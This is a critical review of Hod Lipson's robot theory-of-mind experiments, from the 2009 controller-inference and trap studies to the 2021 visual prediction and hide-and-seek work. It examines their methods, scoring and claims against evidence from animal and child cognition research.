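# Hod Lipson's work on robots that model other agents as a form of theory of mind

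## Theory of mind and Lipson's first robot experiments with it

Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has built machines that learn to predict what another robot will do, and has presented this as an early form of theory of mind. According to his Columbia Engineering faculty profile, *Hod Lipson*, he moved to Columbia in 2015 after fourteen years at Cornell University, where he began this work.

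Theory of mind is the ability to recognise that others have their own beliefs, goals and view of the world, and to predict their behaviour from these. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about those states can be used to predict what another animal will do.

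Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had lived in the laboratory since before her first birthday. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. The trainer paused the tape in its last few seconds, gave her two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the person stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the right one in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem in which heavy cement blocks weighed the box down.

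Premack and Woodruff set out several possible explanations for Sarah's score. She might have seen similar sequences of events before and picked the picture that completed a familiar one. They favoured the explanation that she attributed to the person a desire for the bananas and some knowledge of how to reach them. A third possibility, which they called empathy, is that she put herself in the person's place and chose what she would have done. They proposed testing this last explanation by changing the person on the tape. If Sarah's choices vary with who is in the cage, she cannot be relying only on her own preferences.

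Researchers have faced this problem ever since. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, they already agreed by 1997 that great apes predict others' behaviour from cues, but disagreed over whether apes do so by understanding the mental states behind it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* gives an example of the alternative, "behaviour reading". An animal can predict that a person will approach an object if her eyes are open and her body faces it. This rule is usually right, although it refers only to things in plain view and not to what the person sees or wants.

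Psychologists devised the false-belief test to distinguish the two. It asks whether an observer can predict the action of someone who believes something untrue. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes the Sally-Anne version, in which a child watches a short scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but a child who only keeps track of the marble will say the box. If Anne had left the marble alone, both ways of thinking would have produced the same answer, and the test could not have distinguished them.

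Even so, an animal might pass some versions of the false-belief test by following a clever enough rule, such as "people go back to where they last put a thing", which is one reason researchers still disagree about animals. For a long time they thought only humans could understand that others hold false beliefs. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, discusses an experiment in which great apes passed a version that tracks where they look in anticipation.

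Roboticists have often used the term more loosely. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, notes that theory of mind has no single definition and takes it to mean the ability to explain and predict the actions of oneself and other intelligent agents. A machine could meet that standard by prediction alone, so whether Lipson's robots have a theory of mind depends a good deal on the definition.

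### How the observer learns the actor's controller

Lipson's first two papers on the subject appeared in 2009, both written with Kyung-Joong Kim, who was then at Cornell and at Sejong University in Seoul. The July paper, *Towards a “Theory of Mind” in Simulated Robots*, defines theory of mind as one agent having an explicit model of another agent's mind. Kim and Lipson treat the neural network that drives the other robot as its "mind", so the task is to reverse-engineer this hidden controller from the robot's movements. They wanted to do this because a robot may have to deal with a machine whose controller is secret, damaged or old, and because knowing how an opponent will react helps in a contest.

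The first robot, the actor, is a simulated vehicle with two light sensors. Its network turns the sensor readings into a speed and a steering angle. Nobody writes this network by hand. An evolutionary algorithm starts with twenty random networks, makes one mutated copy of each, and keeps the twenty of the forty that bring the robot closest to a light. It repeats this for up to fifty generations. Every connection weight w has its own step size σ, and mutation changes both:

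σ′ = σ · exp(τ · N(0,1))

w′ = w + σ′ · N(0,1)

Here N(0,1) is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and τ is a constant that depends on the number of weights. The size of the mutations therefore evolves along with the weights. The evolved networks steer the robot to the light along curved and sometimes looping paths. This suits the experiment because a robot that drove straight at the light would be easy to predict.

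The observer then runs the same kind of evolution with a different goal. A candidate network scores well if it drives a simulated robot from the actor's starting position along the path the actor took. The algorithm compares the changes in the x and y coordinates at each step of the two paths.

One path is not enough to identify a controller, because many different networks can reproduce it. More paths help, some far more than others. So the observer keeps several good candidates and predicts the path each would produce for every possible light position. It moves the light to the position where the predicted paths lie farthest apart, and the actor runs again. Because the candidates disagree there, the new path will contradict some of them. The observer adds this path to its record, resumes the search from the latest candidates, and repeats the process. In one simulator, after eleven paths,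 the candidates moved much as the actor did. Their weights differed from the actor's, but for most sensor readings they gave very similar speeds and steering angles.

This is the estimation-exploration algorithm. Its estimation step fits models to the data, and its exploration step chooses the next piece of data. It came from Lipson's earlier work on self-models, a robot's learned models of its own body. In *Inference of other's internal neural models from active observation*, a follow-up without Lipson, Kim and Cho (2015) trace the algorithm to his work with the roboticist Josh Bongard. Bongard and Lipson's four-legged robot had no description of its own shape. It moved its motors, fitted several candidate models of its body to the resulting sensor readings, and then tried a movement for which the models predicted different readings. Kim and Lipson applied the same procedure to another agent's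 controller.

### The trap

The observer then uses its model of the actor to try to place the light so that the actor drives into a trap on its way there. Manipulation was thus part of the design from the start, and Lipson commented on it again in 2021.

For comparison, Kim and Lipson used "straight-line estimation", which assumes that the actor will head directly for the light. The model-based observer looks for a light position that makes the actor's predicted path run through the trap. Kim and Lipson tried this with the best single network and with an ensemble of the best five. They measured error as the distance by which the actor missed the trap, averaged over 100 trap positions. They ran the test in two simulators: PhysX, a general physics engine, and EnKi, which simulates a small two-wheeled robot called the E-Puck. In a harder PhysX version, the actor had extra sensors to detect the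 trap and had evolved to avoid it.

In *Towards a simple Robotic Theory of Mind* (September 2009), Kim and Lipson moved to physical E-Puck robots. A motion-capture system recorded the robot's path by tracking reflective balls on top of it. The actor's network still evolved in simulation, and the observer tested its candidates there. Only the recorded paths and the final attempts at the trap came from real robots. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, Kim and Lipson took readings from the robot's sensors at 129 positions and 15 angles and built them into the simulator. In this version the observer chose the actor's next starting point rather than the position of the light.

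| Setting | One network | Five networks | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX | 3.87 ± 0.69 | 1.10 ± 0.28 | 5.93 ± 0.54 |
| PhysX, actor senses the trap | 18.29 ± 2.72 | 11.97 ± 2.24 | 18.21 ± 2.60 |
| EnKi | 0.89 ± 0.30 | 29.08 ± 5.75 | 10.75 ± 1.26 |
| E-Puck set-up, simulated | 35.37 ± 3.35 | not tried | 54.28 ± 2.84 |
| E-Puck set-up, physical (10 points) | 26.59 ± 9.33 | not tried | 34.80 ± 7.66 |

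In the plain PhysX test, one network cuts the error by about a third, and an ensemble of five cuts it by four fifths. The largest gain is in EnKi, where a single network has less than a tenth of the error of the straight-line guess. But the ensemble has almost three times the error of the straight-line guess in EnKi, and neither paper explains why.

Against an actor that senses the trap, the single network is no better than a straight line. The ensemble reduces the error there from 18.21 to 11.97, although the difference is a little under two standard errors. Kim and Lipson write in the July paper that the model's error is substantially lower in all cases, but this is not true of two of the six comparisons in their table. In each simulator one of the two versions beats the straight line, but it is not always the same version, and the papers give users no way to know in advance which to choose.

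The physical result is weaker than it looks. The average error falls by about 8, but the margin on the model's result alone is more than 9. If these margins are standard errors, as the July table defines them, we cannot tell from ten trials whether the improvement is real or due to chance. The simulated version of the same set-up, with 100 trap positions, shows a solid gain, so the physical test may have been too small.

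### What the observer had to start with

Even if the model had won every comparison, it would still be a model of a rather simple kind of mind. The actor's network is feed-forward, so it converts the current sensor readings into movement and stores nothing. Because the actor has no belief about where the light is, it cannot have a false one, and the observer cannot take a Sally-Anne test. The observer recovers a rule that links light to movement, which a sceptic could fairly call very precise behaviour reading.

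The observer never receives the actor's sensor readings. To predict the actor's path, it has to run a candidate network on the light levels that the actor would meet at each point along the way. This goes beyond extrapolating from the actor's earlier path, and it resembles what psychologists call the simulation theory of mind, which holds that people understand others by putting themselves in their place. But Kim and Lipson built the simulator that calculates those light levels, so the observer did not have to discover that the actor senses light, or how.

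They also gave the observer the actor's position and the structure of its network. The position came as exact x and y coordinates from the simulator or the motion-capture system, so the observer never had to find a robot in an image. The observer already had the network's inputs, outputs and layout and searched only for its weights, a limit that Kim and Lipson acknowledge at the end of the September paper. Kim and Cho liken this to two animals of the same species. In their follow-up, they also tried an observer that had to search for the layout and the weights together, but they still gave it the coordinates. In Lipson's 2021 study, the observer works from camera images and has no description of the actor's controller.

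In the years between, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought the false-belief test to learned models of this kind. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, they trained a network, ToMnet, to predict the moves of simulated agents in small grid worlds from examples of their past behaviour. In the key experiment, an agent could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it, and the objects in the grid sometimes swapped places. When a swap happened out of its sight, the agent tended to head back to where it had last seen its preferred object, and ToMnet predicted this even after training without any swaps. ToMnet was worse at judging how far an agent could see, and overestimated the effect of distant changes. It was also given the complete state of the grid, and Rabinowitz and colleagues left three-dimensional visual scenes, and observers with a limited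 view of their own, to future work.

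## How the 2021 observer predicts a robot's path from images

Lipson returned to the problem with Boyuan Chen, then a doctoral student at Columbia, and Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist there. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* (Chen, Vondrick and Lipson, 2021), they asked whether an observer can predict an actor's behaviour from camera images alone, a task they call visual behaviour modelling. Unlike the 2009 observer, this one gets neither coordinates nor the controller's layout.

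The actor is a two-wheeled, 3D-printed robot. It drives around a playpen of roughly 3 by 2 feet, according to Columbia Engineering's press release, *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (Evarts, 2021). The robot drives on a large television screen covered with a clear acrylic sheet. The screen is 57.5 by 33 inches, according to *Supporting Material for Visual Behavior Modelling for Robotic Theory of Mind* (Chen, Vondrick and Lipson), so the playpen probably takes up only part of it. A computer draws "food" on the screen as green circles and picks a random position for the obstacle, a red cardboard box that the researchers then put in place. A camera films everything from above. The researchers also cover the robot with a black cylinder, because the direction of its wheels would otherwise show where it was about to go.

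They programmed four behaviours into the actor by hand:

- **Straight line:** the actor drives directly to the green circle.
- **Elbow:** it first drives to a point about halfway along but off to one side, then turns towards the circle.
- **Zigzag:** it passes through two points, one on each side of the direct line, before it reaches the circle.
- **Single food with obstacle:** it drives straight to the circle if the circle is visible, and otherwise stays where it is.

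A program calculates from known positions whether the actor can see a food circle. It draws a line from the centre of the robot to the centre of the circle and checks whether the line crosses the box. Chen and colleagues write that the actor needs no sensor for this, although Evarts writes in the press release that it could sometimes "see a green circle in its camera". If the centre of a circle lies just behind the corner of the box, the whole circle counts as hidden, even though a real camera on the robot might pick up its edge.

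### From a video to a prediction

Suppose the actor makes an elbow run. The camera films it from start to finish, and a program combines the frames into one image, the motion smear. It does this by keeping the lowest value that each pixel had in any frame:

S(p) = min over t of Iₜ(p)

Here Iₜ(p) is the value of pixel p in frame t. When the black robot passes over a pixel, the value there drops and stays low, so the robot leaves a dark trail. Because a minimum can never make a pixel lighter, the green circle representing the food disappears only when the robot drives onto it.

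The network receives an image showing the first half of the robot's run as a smear, and outputs a similar image of the whole run. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The network gets no labels identifying the robot, the food, the box or which of the four behaviours the actor is following.

The first part of the network, the encoder, consists of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each stop, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern occurs. The grids move two positions at a time, which halves the width and height. After four such layers, the image is 4 × 4 positions, and each position holds 128 numbers that summarise a large part of the scene. The network can therefore relate things that are far apart, such as the robot and the food.

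The second part, the decoder, enlarges the result again in four steps. It also produces rough colour images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, and passes each to the next step, which adds detail. Chen and colleagues took this multi-scale design from earlier research on video, including Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun's *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015). They report that the whole network has 12 convolutional layers and about 570,000 parameters.

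During training, an algorithm adjusts these parameters to reduce the mean squared error between the predicted image ŷ and the real one y:

L = (1/N) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

The sum runs over all N = 12,288 values. In the elbow example, a good prediction continues the trail from the bend to the circle and erases most of the green.

### Why the observer draws the outcome

Many video predictors produce only the next frame. To look further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as input, so their errors build up. Chen and colleagues avoid this by predicting the end of the run directly. They also think the outcome matters more for theory of mind than the individual steps. If a colleague gets up with an empty cup and walks towards the coffee machine, we can predict that they will soon be back at their desk with a full cup, even though we cannot predict each movement.

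Chen and colleagues also wanted the observer to work without symbols, such as a label for "food" or a fixed list of moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet received a ready-made description of its grid and chose among discrete moves. Chen and colleagues object that this leaves unexplained where such categories come from and what connects them to the world.

This is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines it as the problem of how an AI system's representations and outputs can have meaning independently of the people who interpret them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) illustrates it with a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. They can look up any character and find related characters, but they still do not know Chinese.

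Chen and colleagues argue that their observer avoids Harnad's symbol grounding problem because it works only with pixels. They are right that the problem concerns systems that work with symbols, but that doesn't show that the predicted image means anything to the network. The image is a grid of colour values until someone recognises a robot and its food in it. In the experiment, the researchers wrote a separate program to do this, which found the path and the food by their colours.

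Because the observer predicts in images, researchers can inspect its predictions directly and test it without using language. A child who takes the Sally-Anne test has to understand and answer a question, so a wrong answer may reflect poor language rather than a poor grasp of Sally's belief.

Chen and colleagues also suggest an evolutionary reason. They think image processing is older than symbolic reasoning, and that our primate ancestors may have pictured what others would do long before they could put it into words. An animal that pictures a predator's next move could react with the same abilities it uses when it actually sees one. Lipson makes a similar comparison in the press release: "We humans also think visually sometimes." The experiment shows that a machine can make simple predictions of this kind without symbols, but it cannot show whether visual prediction evolved before symbolic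 reasoning.

Chen and colleagues admit that the method is also inefficient. The network takes in more than 12,000 numbers and outputs as many to predict behaviour that a few nested conditions describe completely.

### What the 98.5% measures

Chen and colleagues recorded 2,400 pairs of images, divided equally among the four behaviours, and set aside 20% for testing. They did this before turning each pair into ten by rotating and mirroring it at random, so that copies of one recording could not end up in both the training and test sets. On the test set, the observer succeeded in 98.5% of cases on average.

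The paper reports a test set of 1,200 pairs for each behaviour, or 4,800 in all. That total is ten times 480, which is 20 per cent of 2,400. This suggests that the test pairs are transformed copies of 480 recordings rather than 4,800 independent scenes.

The true number may be a little lower still. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues describe 100 test recordings that they expanded into 1,000 pairs, using only left-right and up-down flips. Two kinds of flip give at most four different versions of an image, so at least six of every ten copies would be exact repeats. The scored pairs in Chen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Generalist Robots through Visual World Modeling* (2022), fit this account:

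| Behaviour | Input | Success rate | Scored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | First half of the run | 99.90% | 980 |
| Elbow | First half of the run | 98.94% | 944 |
| Zigzag | First half of the run | 96.70% | 999 |
| Single food with obstacle | First frame only | 98.52% | 811 |

The scored pairs total 3,734, which is exactly 93.35% of 4,000. Chen and colleagues report that they could score the same share of cases, so the test set probably held 1,000 pairs per behaviour, made from 100 recordings each. A failure rate of 1.5% would then mean about six failures in 400 recordings, which is still a good result, but the thousands of pairs make it look more precise than it is.

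Chen and colleagues left out the other 6.65% because their scoring program could not reliably find the path or the food in the real image. They say this happened mostly when the path was very short and the robot already covered much of the food. If there were 1,000 pairs per behaviour, the obstacle behaviour, the only one of the four in which visibility matters, accounts for 189 of the 266 missing pairs, so almost a fifth of its test cases went unscored.

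In the remaining cases, the program found the outline of the predicted path and measured the shortest distance from it to the centre of the green circle. The prediction counted as a success if this distance was no more than the robot's diameter. When the robot should have stayed still, its predicted position had to match its starting position within a reasonable limit.

This rule is sometimes too strict. The program looks only at the largest connected outline, so it can fail a prediction because of a gap in the trail. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to such gaps. But the rule is also lenient, because it ignores the shape of the path. If the network drew a straight line to the food when the actor was about to zigzag, the prediction would pass.

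The observer worked from an image of the initial scene only for the obstacle behaviour, although Chen and colleagues describe its input this way in general in their abstract. For the other three behaviours, the input already showed the first half of the path, and the actor always ended up at the green circle. A program that extended the trail to the nearest green patch would probably score very well on these three. Kim and Lipson had compared their 2009 observer with a straight-line guess, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. Their sample images generally match the real paths, bends included, so the network does seem to have learned more than to extend the trail, but the success rate does not measure how much more.

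The obstacle behaviour is a better test because the network has to predict from the first frame alone whether the robot will move at all, which depends on whether the box stands between the robot and the food. Chen and colleagues studied this more closely in a separate test with two circles, where the box could hide one of them.

### Predictions from the first frame alone

At the start of a run, the image doesn't show whether the robot will follow a straight line, an elbow or a zigzag. To see how the observer handles this ambiguity, Chen and colleagues trained it on the first frame alone for all four behaviours. Some of its predictions were blurry trails, and others showed just one of the possible paths.

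The blur comes from the squared error. Suppose a pixel will turn out black (0) in half of the possible futures and white (1) in the other half. If the network predicts the value v, its expected error is

½ · v² + ½ · (1 − v)²

The expected squared error is smallest at v = ½, where it equals ¼. Predicting black or white gives an expected error of ½. The network therefore does best by predicting grey, even though the pixel will never be grey. Mathieu and colleagues also note that the average of any two equally likely values minimises the squared error, however improbable that average is.

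Chen and colleagues see the blur as an advantage because it lets an image show uncertainty. This is plausible, because if the robot will cross a white pixel with probability q, the best prediction for that pixel is 1 − q. A perfectly trained network would therefore produce a map of where the robot is likely to go. Chen and colleagues also gave the observer longer and longer stretches of a run to see whether the blur would clear. They show examples of these predictions but do not measure the blur.

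The sharp predictions are harder to explain under this interpretation. When several paths were possible, a network that really minimised the squared error would average them rather than pick one. A sharp trail from this observer therefore does not guarantee that the actor had only one option.

Averaging also loses information about which pixels belong together. If the actor were equally likely to make an elbow to the left or to the right, the averaged image would show two faint trails. Two robots that each took one of those routes half the time would produce the same image, so someone who did not already know there was only one robot could not tell from the image.

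Researchers in video prediction usually treat the blur as a fault. Mathieu and colleagues found that a multi-scale design does not remove it, so they added a second network that learns to tell real frames from generated ones. Averaged frames are easy to recognise as generated, so training pushes the first network to produce frames that could really occur. Chen and colleagues adopted the multi-scale design but kept the squared error.

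*Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (2025) reports that the same blur still occurs in a model that predicts a single future, while a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, makes sharp predictions. In *Learning Video Dynamics with Predictive Differentiable Rendering*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that diffusion methods produce a distribution over possible outcomes but need much more computation. A diffusion-based observer could draw the left turn and the right turn as separate images, which would be more useful to a robot that has to stay out of the actor's way.

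## Does the observer track what the other robot can see?

To test whether the observer takes the actor's view into account, Chen and colleagues set out two green circles and programmed the actor to drive in a straight line to the nearest one it could see. If the red box hid the nearer circle, the actor went to the farther one. The researchers call this a false-belief test.

The observer looks down from above, so it sees both circles in every scene. If it assumes that the actor sees everything it sees, it will always predict a path to the nearer circle, and it will be wrong whenever the box hides that circle from the actor.

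Chen and colleagues started with 600 pairs of training images, which they again expanded tenfold, to 6,000. They trained one observer only on scenes in which the actor could see the nearer circle, and another on a set in which the box hid that circle in half of the scenes. They ran the experiment with three random seeds, which changed both the data split and the network's training.

| Training scenes | Success when the nearer circle is visible | Success when it is hidden |
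|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 97.3% | 56.82% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.21% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the 56.82% result that the observer trained on visible scenes did not account for the difference between the actor's view and its own. They think an observer has to learn perspective taking from examples of both kinds of scene.

But an observer that ignored the actor's view altogether should have done much worse, because it would have drawn a path to the nearer circle in every hidden case and almost always been wrong. One possible explanation is that the actor never drove through the box during training, so the network learned that dark trails do not cross red areas. It may sometimes have drawn the trail to the other circle only because the box stood in front of the nearer one. Some trails may also have been so blurred that they reached towards both circles, and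 the lenient scoring rule could have counted these as correct.

### Ignorance and false belief

In the Sally-Anne test, Sally falsely believes that the marble is in her basket. The actor in the two-circle test doesn't know about the hidden circle, but it has no such false belief. Its program looks only for the nearest visible circle, and it finds that circle correctly, although one could say that it mistakes this circle for the nearest one in the playpen.

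Chen and colleagues say the design counts as a false-belief test because the observer, after training only on visible scenes, has the wrong idea of the actor's policy. In the Sally-Anne test, however, the child has to realise that Sally is mistaken.

The researchers could have given the actor a false belief by showing it a circle, moving the circle while the box blocked its view, and programming the actor to return to the circle's old place. DeepMind tested ToMnet on a similar case, in which objects swapped places out of an agent's sight. A single image of the starting scene can't show a change that the actor missed.

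The two-circle test is closer to a test of visual perspective taking, or working out what another agent can and cannot see from where it stands. *Differing views* describes two levels of this ability, which Flavell and colleagues distinguished in children. At Level 1, a child knows that another person may not see an object that she sees. At Level 2, she also knows that the same object can look different from another side. To test Level 2, an experimenter places a picture of a turtle between herself and the child, then asks the child whether the experimenter sees the turtle standing on its feet or lying on its back. The two-circle test involves only Level 1, which children master by the age of two.

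### One line for seeing and driving

Even for Level 1, the design has a serious problem. The straight line that decides whether the actor can see a circle is also the line it drives along, so a box that hides a circle always stands in the way of it too. Either of these rules would lead the observer to the right prediction:

- **Sight:** the actor goes to the nearest circle it can see.
- **Path:** the actor goes to the nearest circle it can reach in a straight line without crossing anything red.

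The path rule doesn't depend on what the actor can see. Since the actor works without a sensor, the path rule describes its program at least as well as the sight rule does. The two rules differ only if the line passes so close to the box that the robot could see the circle but would hit the corner on the way.

Chen and colleagues also took scenes in which the box hid the nearer circle and moved the box in front of the farther one. In both examples they show, the observer changed its prediction and drew a path to the nearer circle. They take this as further evidence that the observer recognises the difference between its own view and the actor's. The check shows that the prediction depends on where the box is, and that the network has not just learned to favour one of the circles. But moving the box clears both the actor's view of the nearer circle and its path there, so the change fits both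 rules.

They then rebuilt the experiment in simulation to test the observer on unfamiliar scenes. Changing the size of the robot, the box or the circles reduced the observer's performance only slightly. The network is therefore unlikely to have memorised particular pixel arrangements, but the result can't distinguish between the two rules because neither depends on size.

Colour mattered more. Chen and colleagues gradually shifted the colours of the food and the box towards each other, and the observer did worse at a shift of 40% and failed at 60%. If these figures measure how far each colour had moved towards the other, the two would have been identical at 50%, and at 60% the food would have been redder than the box, so a person who knew only that green means food and red means obstacle would fail too.

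To tell whether the observer tracks the robot's view of the circle or its path there, the researchers would need objects that block only one of them. A clear screen would leave the circle visible but stop the robot from reaching it. A curtain that the robot could push through would hide the circle without blocking the path.

### The same problem with chimpanzees

Primatologists have had a similar dispute since 2000, when Hare, Call and colleagues published *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. They let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly all the food that they could easily see and reach. But when only the subordinate could see one of the pieces, it often got that piece. It might have just watched where the dominant was going and gone the other way. To rule this out, Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a small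 head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in.

This resembles the two-circle test, with the subordinate as the observer and the dominant as the actor. But the primatologists also tried a clear barrier, which the dominant could see through. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that the subordinates then no longer preferred the food behind the barrier. If they had merely liked to take food from behind an obstacle, they should have kept this preference.

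Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, could not reproduce the main result. In eight experiments with seven chimpanzees, subordinates usually ended up with more of the hidden food, but perhaps only because the dominant had already taken the visible piece. The subordinates did not reach for the hidden food first, and it made no difference whether the barrier was clear or opaque.

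A year later, Povinelli went further and argued that better controls could not settle the question. To judge that a rival has seen the food, a chimpanzee must first notice something observable, such as the rival facing the food. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) point out in *Chimpanzee minds* that the chimpanzee could then rely on behaviour reading alone, using a rule such as "don't go after food that a dominant has faced".

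They suggested a test that might avoid this problem. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and everything goes dark. She then tries a blue one and can still see. Later, she can beg from either of two people, one wearing the red bucket and the other wearing the blue one. She has never watched anyone else wear these buckets, so she has had no chance to learn a rule about how people behave in them. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she is probably using her own experience to work out who can see her.

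Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tried a version of this with 47 apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*. Some of the apes learned that a new barrier was opaque, while others learned that they could see through a barrier that looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which a person saw an object go into one of two boxes, then hid behind the barrier while someone else took the object away. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the person would wrongly expect to find the object. The two groups did not differ in where they looked first, so the evidence comes from how long they looked.

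The 2021 observer could not take this test. It sees everything through an overhead camera, and the box has never blocked the observer's view of a circle, so it has no experience of being unable to see one from which to work out what the actor can see.

The observer also lacks a defence available for chimpanzees against explanations based on behaviour rules. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that such explanations seem ad hoc, because there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences they would need to learn the rules. We know the observer had those experiences, because half of its training scenes in the balanced version showed exactly what the actor does when the box is in the way.

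### What further tests could establish

Chen and colleagues reply that no theory-of-mind experiment, with humans or robots, can prove with certainty that an observer fully models the actor rather than just appearing to. They still think their results suggest that the observer represents the actor's mental state, "at least implicitly". They are right about certainty, but an experiment can rule out a particular alternative explanation, and theirs did not rule out the path rule.

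Researchers also have more control over a robot than over an ape. They can decide exactly what the robot learns from, which makes it easier to tell whether its success depends on having seen similar cases. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin considered this question for systems like ToMnet in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built an open-source variant, ToMnet-N, which predicts an agent's moves one at a time. To make shortcuts harder to learn, they removed the part of the network that processes an agent's past behaviour and generated more varied maps.

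ToMnet-N predicted the agents' paths accurately in a test modelled on Sally-Anne, but Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which came from false-belief scenarios. Their short paper does not compare ToMnet-N with a version trained without those scenarios, so it offers little direct support for this explanation. The original ToMnet had made the right kind of prediction even without training on swaps. Chen and colleagues did make such a comparison, and their observer's success on hidden circles fell from 100% to 56.82% when its training included no hidden cases. Language models can exploit similar patterns. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that simple shortcuts work on four of eight theory-of-mind datasets, with up to 99% accuracy on some questions.

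Researchers can also look inside an artificial observer. Van der Vaart and Verbrugge (2008), in *Agent-based Models for Animal Cognition*, saw this as a major advantage over studying animals, although they warned that neural networks are hard to interpret. Researchers have since made some progress. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in the *ToM4AI* volume describes how researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to read out what characters in a story believe. When they used these probes to alter a language model's activity, the model's answers about beliefs changed too.

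A probe could similarly test whether the 2021 observer represents that a circle is hidden from the actor. But the researchers would still need scenes in which the actor's view of a circle is blocked and its path is clear, or the reverse. Otherwise, the probe might only detect that the observer represents a blocked path.

### A robot that hides

In May 2021, Lipson's group presented an observer without a full overhead view. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) had two small wheeled robots play hide-and-seek in an arena 1.2 metres square with three obstacles. An overhead camera still tracked markers on the robots, but the hider received only what an onboard camera could have captured. A program turned this information into an overhead map, with the areas outside the hider's view in a different colour. The map showed the seeker only when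 it was in the hider's view.

The seeker follows a fixed program. If it sees the hider, it plans a route around the obstacles and drives towards it. If it loses sight of the hider, it goes to where it last saw the hider and then explores the arena.

This set-up avoids the main problem with the two-circle test. An obstacle can block the seeker's view without keeping it from reaching the hider, so the hider cannot treat being out of sight as being out of reach. The seeker also sometimes heads for a place the hider has already left. It is then acting on outdated information, much as Sally does, but Chen, Hu and colleagues do not score these cases separately.

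To choose a hiding place, the hider goes through these steps:

1. It picks a possible destination and plans a path there. Two images represent the path, one showing how often the robot will visit each point and the other showing in what order.
2. A neural network combines these images with the hider's starting map and predicts the seeker's map at a later time. This shows both where the seeker will be and what it will see.
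3. A second network judges from the predicted map whether the seeker will have caught the hider.
4. The hider repeats this for every tenth step of the path and adds up the results.

The total risk of a destination g is

V(g) = Σₖ vₖ

where vₖ is 1 if the second network predicts capture at check k, and 0 otherwise. A path on which the seeker catches the hider early gets a higher total, because the later checks count as captures too. The hider compares 121 destinations in this way, which takes about 1.4 seconds, and drives to one of the safest.

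In simulation, the system correctly predicted whether the seeker would catch the hider in 88.45% of 1,000 new examples. Accuracy was 76.61% for a version that predicted the hider's own future view instead of the seeker's, and 76.40% for one that predicted capture directly from the hider's starting view and planned path. On the physical robots, the full system predicted capture with 88.39% accuracy. Chen, Hu and colleagues show some successful escapes by the physical hider but do not report how many games it won.

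The gain of about 12 percentage points is good evidence that modeling the seeker helps. But it is unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting what the seeker sees, because the predicted map also shows where the seeker will be. Testing a version that predicted only the seeker's position would have helped to separate the two.

During training, the hider also received the seeker's actual views as the correct answers, so it did not have to infer them from the seeker's behaviour. In the January paper, Chen and colleagues had objected to earlier experiments that gave observers private information such as the actor's motor commands. The seeker's view is private too, although the hider does not receive it after training.

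In a further simulated test, Chen, Hu and colleagues measured how often the system correctly ranked two destinations by risk. It was right 75.29% of the time when predicting 200 steps ahead, the longest period in its training, and 72.77% of the time at 350 steps, an impressively small drop. They describe this in the abstract as extrapolating 175% beyond the training period, but 350 steps is 175% of that period, or 75% beyond it.

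All these results depend on a seeker that never changes its strategy. If the seeker learned where the hider tended to go, the hider's predictions could quickly become unreliable. Chen, Hu and colleagues leave opponents that change strategy to future work.

Unlike the overhead observer, the hider has its own viewpoint, so researchers could give it something like the bucket test. It would first learn from its own camera that it can see through one kind of screen but not another, and its training would include no examples of the seeker's view through these screens. If it then chose to hide behind the opaque kind, it would be using its own experience to predict what the seeker can see.

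## What Lipson and Chen claimed, and how it was received

Lipson and Chen made stronger claims for the January 2021 study in public than in the paper, where Chen and colleagues suggest only that their approach "may be a precursor" to theory of mind. They call what they tested "theory of behaviour" and deliberately leave aside whether the observer can work out the actor's goal. They argue that the actor may not have an explicit goal, and that an observer would need symbolic reasoning to represent one.

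Columbia's press release, published the same day, is less careful. In it, Evarts writes that the observer learned to predict its partner's "goal and path" 98 times out of 100. She also quotes Chen's best-known remark about the study, that the observer's ability to put itself in its partner's shoes and understand whether the partner could see the green circle is "perhaps a primitive form of empathy".

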